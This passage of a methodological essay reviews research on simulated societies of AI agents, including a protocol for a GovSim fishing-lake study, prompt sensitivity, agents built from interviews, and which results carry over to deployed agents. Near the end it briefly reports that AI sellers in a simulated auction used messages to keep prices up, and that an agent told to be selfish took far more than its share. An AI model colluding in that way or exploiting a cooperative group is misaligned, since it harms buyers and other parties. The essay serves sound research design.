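A design without human characters can still be too limited to support claims about societies of AI agents. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) propose four properties that a society of AI agents needs. They argue that such a society is more than a large collection of agents and should not be treated as a simulation of human society. The table applies their criteria to the Energy Society.

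| Property | Requirement | Energy Society |
|---|---|---|
| Individualized objectives | Each agent can pursue its own goal, even against the others or the system | Met with the competitive goal, but not with the cooperative one |
| Rules and governance | Shared rules determine what agents may do and see, how conflicts end and what violations cost | Partly met, since code fixes actions and rewards but offers no way to settle disputes |
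| Autonomy | The agents themselves reason and decide | Partly met, since agents choose freely but only among three kinds of action |
| Scale and complexity | A large population interacts over time and produces patterns that its members do not explain separately | Not met, with five agents and 30 rounds |

Five agents that each maximise their own energy satisfy the first property, even though they have the same kind of goal, because their goals can conflict. Agents that all maximise the group's total are closer to a planner, a programmer and a reviewer working on one piece of software, which Lee and colleagues do not consider a society. By this standard, the donations in the Energy Society are evidence of how a team treats its members, but not of whether independent agents would help one another.

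The strategy-writing design has far more agents, but they have less autonomy. Lee and colleagues argue that when trading programs follow fixed rules, the society consists of the firms that own them, not the programs. A strategy that a language model wrote for itself is a borderline case, because the model reasons, but only before play begins. The proposal doesn't define how much autonomy is enough or how many agents count as many, so researchers can use it to compare designs but not to certify one.

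### A protocol for the fishing lake

The strengths and faults of these designs suggest a procedure for studying AI agents. GovSim's lake can serve as the example.

1. Name the agents that the result is about. "AI agents" is too broad. The study might concern assistants that set monthly catches for fishing companies and run on three particular models. Their prompts should then contain what such assistants would read in real use, even if that includes a company's name.

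2. Give the agents goals through payoffs and tools. The prompt states the income per ton, and the harness provides one function that reads the size of the stock and another that submits a catch. Words such as "greedy" and "survive" stay out. If the prompt asks for a selfish strategy, as in the strategy-writing studies, the result shows how a model interprets selfishness and not how selfish it is by default.

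3. Keep memory as a plain log of catches, stock levels and messages. The length of the log is also a design choice, because agents in the Energy Society chose different jobs without one. Running the simulation with two lengths shows whether the result depends on it.

4. Remove human needs and names. Kate becomes agent_4, and nobody has a family or a bedtime. The list of human assumptions in Smallville's components can serve as a checklist. Terms such as "die" also need a literal replacement, such as "receives no further calls".

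5. Vary the framing deliberately, and write several versions of each. One set of prompts presents fishermen, another presents AI agents, and a third might only number the players. All contain the same facts and rewards.

6. Change familiar games. By the earlier audit's measure, models recognise over 90% of studies with public goods and common-pool games, so the lake needs a version in which the textbook answer is wrong. For example, a hatchery could refill it to 100 tons every month, whatever the companies leave. Each agent should then take 20 tons, and one that still takes 10 is following the usual story about overfishing.

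7. Report the complete configuration, including every prompt, the exact models and their settings, the memory rules, the order in which agents act and the random seeds.

Researchers need several versions of each prompt because they cannot easily tell which changes in wording are harmless. Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, simulated a town in which 100 agents decided every day whether to stay at home during an epidemic. Replacing "knows about" the virus with "is aware of" had no significant effect, but replacing "knows" with "learns" made the agents more cautious, probably because it made the virus sound like news.

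They also found no significant difference between giving all 100 agents women's names and calling half of them Jose and half Maria. The agents also had personality traits, which may have mattered more than a name. With only five runs of each version, the experiment could have missed small effects, so it does not show that names have no effect in general.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* used four words to request collective strategies: altruistic, benevolent, prosocial and collective. In the common-pool game, all three models' strategies for "collective" were closer to the selfish ones than to those for the other three words. A study that used only "collective" would have found much less difference between the selfish and collective attitudes.

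Models may recognise a familiar game even when it is presented as a new story. Willis and colleagues disguised the prisoner's dilemma as situations such as a negotiation over trade protocols and removed the technical terms, but the models still wrote strategies from game theory. The disguise did affect the results. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, aggression won in 66% of runs with GPT-4o's standard strategies and in 35% with those from the disguised prompt. Because a new story can change behaviour without preventing recognition, the sixth step changes the rules of the lake.

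For the seventh step, *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard format. It divides a simulation into the environment, the agents, the engine that controls when each agent acts, and the evaluation, so researchers can replace one part without changing the others. Each run stores its full settings, random seeds and a log of events. A study file links these to the hypothesis under test and records the predictions researchers made before the run and the follow-up question the result led to.

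Sarangi and colleagues used this format to find out why simulated social media users write so much alike. Richer personas made the agents' opinions more varied, but not their choice of words. Rewording the instruction to act had a larger effect on how much the agents differed than switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o did. If personas and instructions had not been separate settings, the researchers could easily have attributed the instruction's effect to the personas.

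### Separating the role from the payoffs

The fifth step is more informative if the researcher also varies a second factor. Manoranjan and Gaikwad varied whether agents had a persona and whether they saw the payoffs, but their persona and no-persona prompts also differed in other ways. A cleaner experiment in the lake simulation would compare a fisherman role with an AI agent role. Half of the prompts for each role would include a table of incomes for different catches, and the other half would describe the same incentives in words.

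Suppose that cooperation means taking at most 10 tons. The rates below are invented.

| Role | Payoffs hidden | Payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|
| Fisherman | 80% | 60% |
| AI agent | 65% | 55% |

The framing effect of the role is the difference between the rows. It is 80 − 65 = 15 percentage points when the payoffs are hidden and 60 − 55 = 5 points when they are shown, or 10 points on average. The interaction measures how much the framing effect depends on the payoff table:

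interaction = (80 − 65) − (60 − 55) = 10 points

The fisherman role has three times as much influence when the agents have to work out the incentives themselves, possibly because they use the role to fill in missing information. If the framing effect had been 15 points in both columns, the interaction would be zero, and the role would affect agents equally whether or not they saw the table.

Each percentage should be an average over several wordings. Suppose that the researcher wrote three versions of each prompt with hidden payoffs and obtained these rates, again invented:

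| Role | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisherman | 70% | 82% | 88% | 80% |
| AI agent | 50% | 66% | 79% | 65% |

A study with only one wording per role could have reported any difference from 70 − 79 = −9 points to 88 − 50 = +38 points. With all six wordings, the estimate is 15 points with a standard error of about 10, so the role may have no effect at all. Most of the uncertainty comes from the wording, so the researcher needs more wordings, and running each prompt a thousand more times would not help much. Estimating the interaction requires even more wordings, because it combines the uncertainty of two differences. If the prompts with visible payoffs varied as much, the interaction's standard error would be about 14 points, which is larger than the interaction itself.

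This experiment needs no human participants because it measures how a role changes the behaviour of AI agents. The AI prompt also assigns a role, so it is not a neutral baseline.

### What a prompt cannot remove

An agent called agent_4, with no home or family, still runs on a model that learned about shared lakes from people. The donors in the Energy Society and the "fellow sellers" in the auction had no human biographies either, but they behaved in ways familiar from human stories.

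As in the naming game, this influence limits how researchers can explain a result, but it is not an error in a study of AI agents. If five numbered agents agree to take equal shares of the catch, they did not need a human role to reach that agreement. They may still have learned the idea of equal shares from people. Testing whether they would have reached it otherwise would require models trained on different text, not just a different prompt.

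## What can role-played simulations show about people and about AI agents?

When five simulated fishermen preserve their lake, the result could show something about fishing crews or about the language models that played them. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, and the best evidence about people comes from agents that represent real individuals instead of invented characters.

### Agents built from interviews

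Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on Smallville, took this approach in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 adults in the United States for about two hours each. The questions came from an existing sociological project and ranged from life stories to views on policing. To simulate a participant, the program put the whole interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

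The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they did everything except the interview again. Since people do not always repeat their own answers, the researchers used this second round as the standard:

normalised accuracy = agent's agreement with the person / person's agreement with their own earlier answers

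On the survey, the agents gave the participant's answer 68.85% of the time, and participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85, which is higher than the share of answers the agents got right.

Agents that knew only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, which corresponds to about 58% of answers. If this is the baseline and people's own consistency is the best achievable result, the interview closed 11 points of a gap of about 24, or a little under half.

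In a 2026 revision of the paper, Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and gave some agents a participant's survey answers as well as the interview, leaving out the questions to be predicted. In a sample of 200 participants, these agents matched the person on 73% of answers. Agents given only demographic details matched the person on 61%, but they matched an agent that knew nothing about the person on 75%, so the demographic details left the model close to its generic answers. The results with the richer material are the best evidence so far that a prompt can move a model beyond a stereotype and toward a particular person.

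The economic games are more similar to the fishing lake, and the extra material did not help with them. The table shows the average error in predicting a participant's choice, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| The participant, two weeks later | 0.21 |
| Agent with demographic details | 0.27 |
| The average choice of all participants | 0.28 |
| Agent with the interview | 0.28 |
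| Agent with the interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| Random guess | 0.39 |

Park and colleagues attribute this to the agents' tendency to choose whatever earned more money. An interview shows how people describe themselves, but may reveal little about what they do when money is at stake. The agents also answered separately, so the study cannot show whether a group of them would avoid the premature agreement found in simulated discussions.

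In the five experiments, the effects measured in agents correlated strongly with those measured in people (0.92), but the typical effect in agents was 4.9 times too large. A researcher who used the agents to plan a study would therefore recruit too few participants, since detecting an effect 4.9 times smaller takes about 24 times as many.

After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the researchers founded a company that develops such simulations. The team writes in *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a Stanford HAI policy brief about the original study, that current designs "must cover some distance before their use is reliable".

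### The case for simulated participants

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that researchers can fix the known failures of these simulations, and that most studies have tried only a few of the available remedies. Their evidence includes a study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 experiments on representative American samples. GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the experiments' average effects, after a correction for measurement error.

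For now, they recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities matters more than avoiding false alarms. The interview study supports this limited use. Agents that rank effects correctly but exaggerate their size can help a researcher choose which of ten public health messages to test on people, but they cannot replace the test.

Anthis and colleagues also explain why a stereotyped answer is not always wrong. In 2024, about 90% of executives at the 500 largest American companies were men. A model that makes half of its simulated executives women avoids a stereotype but misrepresents the group. A model that makes most of its simulated American pharmacists men is also wrong, because about 60% of real ones are women. Only data about the real group can show which error a simulation makes.

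Anthis and colleagues suggest asking the model to predict people's behaviour as an expert would, instead of playing a person, because chat models tend to please the user. In Ma's dictator games, prediction and role-play gave similar results. Where this is the case, a researcher needs role-play only if the characters have to interact.

### Do the agents differ enough?

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that language-model agents behave like an "average persona", whereas many group outcomes depend on differences between people. An invented example based on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold models shows why these differences matter.

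Simulated agents can match people on average and still produce the opposite group outcome. Suppose five fishermen share a lake, and each starts to overfish once a certain number of the others do. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2. The first overfishes regardless, the second follows him, and soon all five are overfishing. If five agents simulate them with a threshold of exactly 2 each, none of them starts and the lake survives.

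Wu and colleagues therefore want researchers to limit their claims. If agents match the human average but vary too little, a study may describe general patterns in the group, but not exact proportions or individual paths. If the average is wrong too, the simulation may reveal little about people. To answer questions about tipping points, as in the example, researchers need evidence that the agents vary as people do. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 influential studies and found that 14 compared their agents with some human benchmark. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the spread, and most of those nine found less variation among agents than among people.

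The best reply is that this limit may apply only to today's chat models. Wu and colleagues blame the training objective, which they say rewards common expressions and suppresses rare ones. But pretraining rewards accurate probabilities. If 70% of people answer yes and 30% answer no, a model scores best by predicting those shares, and scores worse if it gives yes a probability near 100%. Post-training is a more likely cause, which is consistent with Binz and colleagues' finding that it makes models less accurate at predicting people.

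Better prompts can also restore some variety. In the revised interview study, the spread of the agents' survey answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread when their prompts included the interview and survey answers instead of demographic details. Nobody has shown the same improvement in the agents' catches, which a simulation of the lake would need.

### What surrounds the agents

*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) argues that even perfect copies of five fishermen would not be enough to simulate them as a group. Group outcomes also depend on who hears what, who acts first, and which actions the rules reward or punish. Researchers often leave these details to the prompt or the software's defaults.

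Suppose a researcher wants to test a new catch limit and adds a sentence about it to all five prompts. All five agents then learn about the limit at the same time. In a real harbour, some fishermen would hear about it late, and others would wait to see whether anyone enforced it. The simulation could overestimate the limit's immediate effect even if each agent reacted as a fisherman would after reading about it. Li and Tao propose that researchers specify separately what each agent can see, when it acts and how its actions change the world, then vary these parts one at a time.

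Li and Tao's argument is a reason to build better environments, not to reject role-play. GovSim already specifies much of what they ask for. Its agents choose their catches privately and simultaneously, then the program publishes the catches and the agents hold a discussion. Li and Tao also acknowledge a drawback, which is that agents in a world with too many fixed rules may only narrate results that the rules have already determined. They report no experiment of their own on how often an underspecified environment changes a study's conclusion.

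Their argument applies to AI agents as well. On Moltbook, new agents' activity fell sharply when the platform limited how much they could post.

### When detail gets in the way

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, object to realism itself. A model helps to explain the world because it leaves most of the world out. Their example is the Bass model, which describes how a new product spreads:

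f(t) = [p + q · F(t)] · [1 − F(t)]

Here F(t) is the share of people who have already adopted the product, and f(t) is the share who adopt it next. The number p measures the influence of advertising, and q measures the influence of other adopters. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.15, 1% of people adopt the product at the start. Once half have it, another 4.25% adopt it in the next step. If q is 0.30 instead, 8% adopt it in that step, so the researcher can see exactly how much word of mouth contributes.

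Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the formula in a model of how a product spreads with 100 language-model agents, including an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony. A step in the model often represents a year, so a conversation lasting minutes has to stand for a year of influence. The researcher also has to keep the two agents from making small talk and force them to reach a decision. These constraints make the simulation too artificial to be realistic. If the prompt tells Stony to buy the product once enough friends own it, the conversation is unnecessary. Without such a rule, the simulation produces a lot of dialogue, but the researcher has no single number to change and no clear explanation of why the product spread.

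A researcher can still learn something by removing whole parts of a simulation. Stopping the firms in *Shall We Team Up* from communicating was a cruder test than adjusting q, but still a causal one. Zeng and colleagues also consider role-play useful when the conversation itself matters, as in training and teaching.

Their objection is much weaker when the subject is AI agents. The Bass model simplifies people to explain them. In a study of AI agents, the language model itself is what is being studied, so its long and unpredictable answers are relevant. An invented childhood for the agent may still be unnecessary detail.

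### GovSim as a test of AI agents

GovSim is a useful test case because it measures cooperation among language models that are playing people. Its roles are less detailed than those in Smallville. Piatti and colleagues gave all agents the same instructions, worded to avoid encouraging either cooperation or greed.

Each model ran 15 times, five in each of the three stories. The table shows the models that preserved the resource for all twelve months in at least one run.

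| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 |

The other eight models in the main comparison never succeeded, and most exhausted the resource in the first month. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures do not show how current models would manage a lake.

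Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures in GovSim to an inability to foresee how today's catch affects later months. Results from another game support this explanation over simple greed. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Fontana and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 was more forgiving than people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Yet the resource in GovSim lasted just over a month with GPT-3.5, so a model can be generous toward a partner and still fail to work out how fast fish reproduce.

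### Which results carry over?

If fishing companies let AI agents set their catches from a shared stock, GovSim's survival rates would be a poor forecast of whether the stock would last, even for the same models. Those rates changed too much between the lake and pasture scenarios.

Models' difficulty with long-term effects is more likely to carry over from a role-played fisherman to a company's software, since the arithmetic is the same for both. Newer models may no longer have this difficulty. A researcher can check by asking them to calculate next month's stock, with and without the role.

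Communication reduced overuse of the resource by 21% in GovSim. Other AI agents could also use messages to agree on limits, but the size of the benefit may depend on the fisherman role, and whether communication helps or harms depends on the incentives. An agreement to catch fewer fish protects the lake's stock, but sellers in the simulated auction used their messages to keep prices up, which harms buyers.

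Piatti and colleagues also tested how an established group copes with a selfish newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents played for three months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The number of successful runs fell from eight to five, which could easily be chance. But the equality score, where 100 means equal total catches, fell from 94 to 72. This shows that one selfish agent can take much more than its share from a cooperative group. It doesn't show how often a deployed agent would be selfish, because the researchers told the newcomer to be selfish.

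Even an unrealistic simulation can be informative when a model clearly fails in it, because a single failure shows that the model can fail that way. It is harder to generalise from a success, because the same model may fail in another scenario.

### Deployed agents have roles too

Removing the role can make a simulation less realistic, because developers and owners also give deployed agents names, job titles and personalities. Li and Tao describe systems in which agents take specialised roles to write software, diagnose patients or reach judicial decisions. Some deployed agents also deal with people, as the Claude model that ran a vending-machine business did with its customers. If a fishing company calls its agent Marina, tells it to be friendly and has it negotiate with the skippers of its boats, a study that replaces this role with the label "agent_4" leaves out instructions that may affect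 the catch.

This is a good argument for copying the deployed agent's prompt, but a weak one for using the fisherman's. Marina's prompt would state what the agent may decide, whom it answers to and how it should speak, but not that it is a man who earns his living from the lake. Some AI products, such as companion characters, do play people with a life story, and a study of those products should include the story. The earlier protocol for the lake allows for this, because it starts from what the agents would read in real use. A second set of runs without Marina's name and personality would then show whether they affect the results.

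The skippers are harder to include. If a language model plays them, the study again depends on how well agents imitate people, even though its conclusion is about AI. A role-played skipper may politely accept a lower catch where a real one would argue. Agents may also treat people differently from other AI systems, as they did when Wang and colleagues told them that the other group was human. Human volunteers, or records of real negotiations, would test Marina better than a second chatbot would.

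### What each kind of study can claim

The table matches common research questions with suitable framings. The framings are suitable only if the prompt does not contain the expected result. More than half of the studies in the PIMMUR audit failed this requirement or could not be shown to meet it.

| Research question | Suitable framing | Comparison needed | Claim allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How would a population answer a survey? | Agents built from real people's interviews or earlier answers | The same people's answers, their own consistency, and agents with only demographic details | An estimate for similar questions and people, with its error |
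| Which message or policy should we test first? | Personas, or a model that predicts as an expert | Results of earlier human experiments, then a new one | A rough ranking to test, but not the size of an effect |
| How would a real crew manage a lake? | Personas based on real fishermen | Groups of fishermen in the same task, including their spread and changes over time | A prediction for similar crews and rules, if it also holds for groups not used to adjust the agents |
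| Can a social mechanism produce a certain pattern? | Agents with realistic differences | Runs without the mechanism, and a simple rule-based model | The mechanism can produce the pattern in these agents, but may not be its cause in people |
| Does a human role change what a model does? | The same task with a human role and an AI role | Several wordings of each prompt | The size of the framing effect for the tested models |
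| How will deployed agents share a resource? | The names, roles, tools and instructions they have in real use | Runs without the name and personality, and records from real use | Expected behaviour of those models in that setup |
| Can a group of AI agents fail in a particular way? | Any setup that could plausibly occur | Repeated runs with and without the suspected cause | The failure is possible under these conditions, but its frequency in real use is unknown |
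| Does a role-play exercise help people learn? | Whatever characters suit the lesson | Learners who trained without it | The exercise's effect on learners, and nothing about the people or AI systems it portrays |
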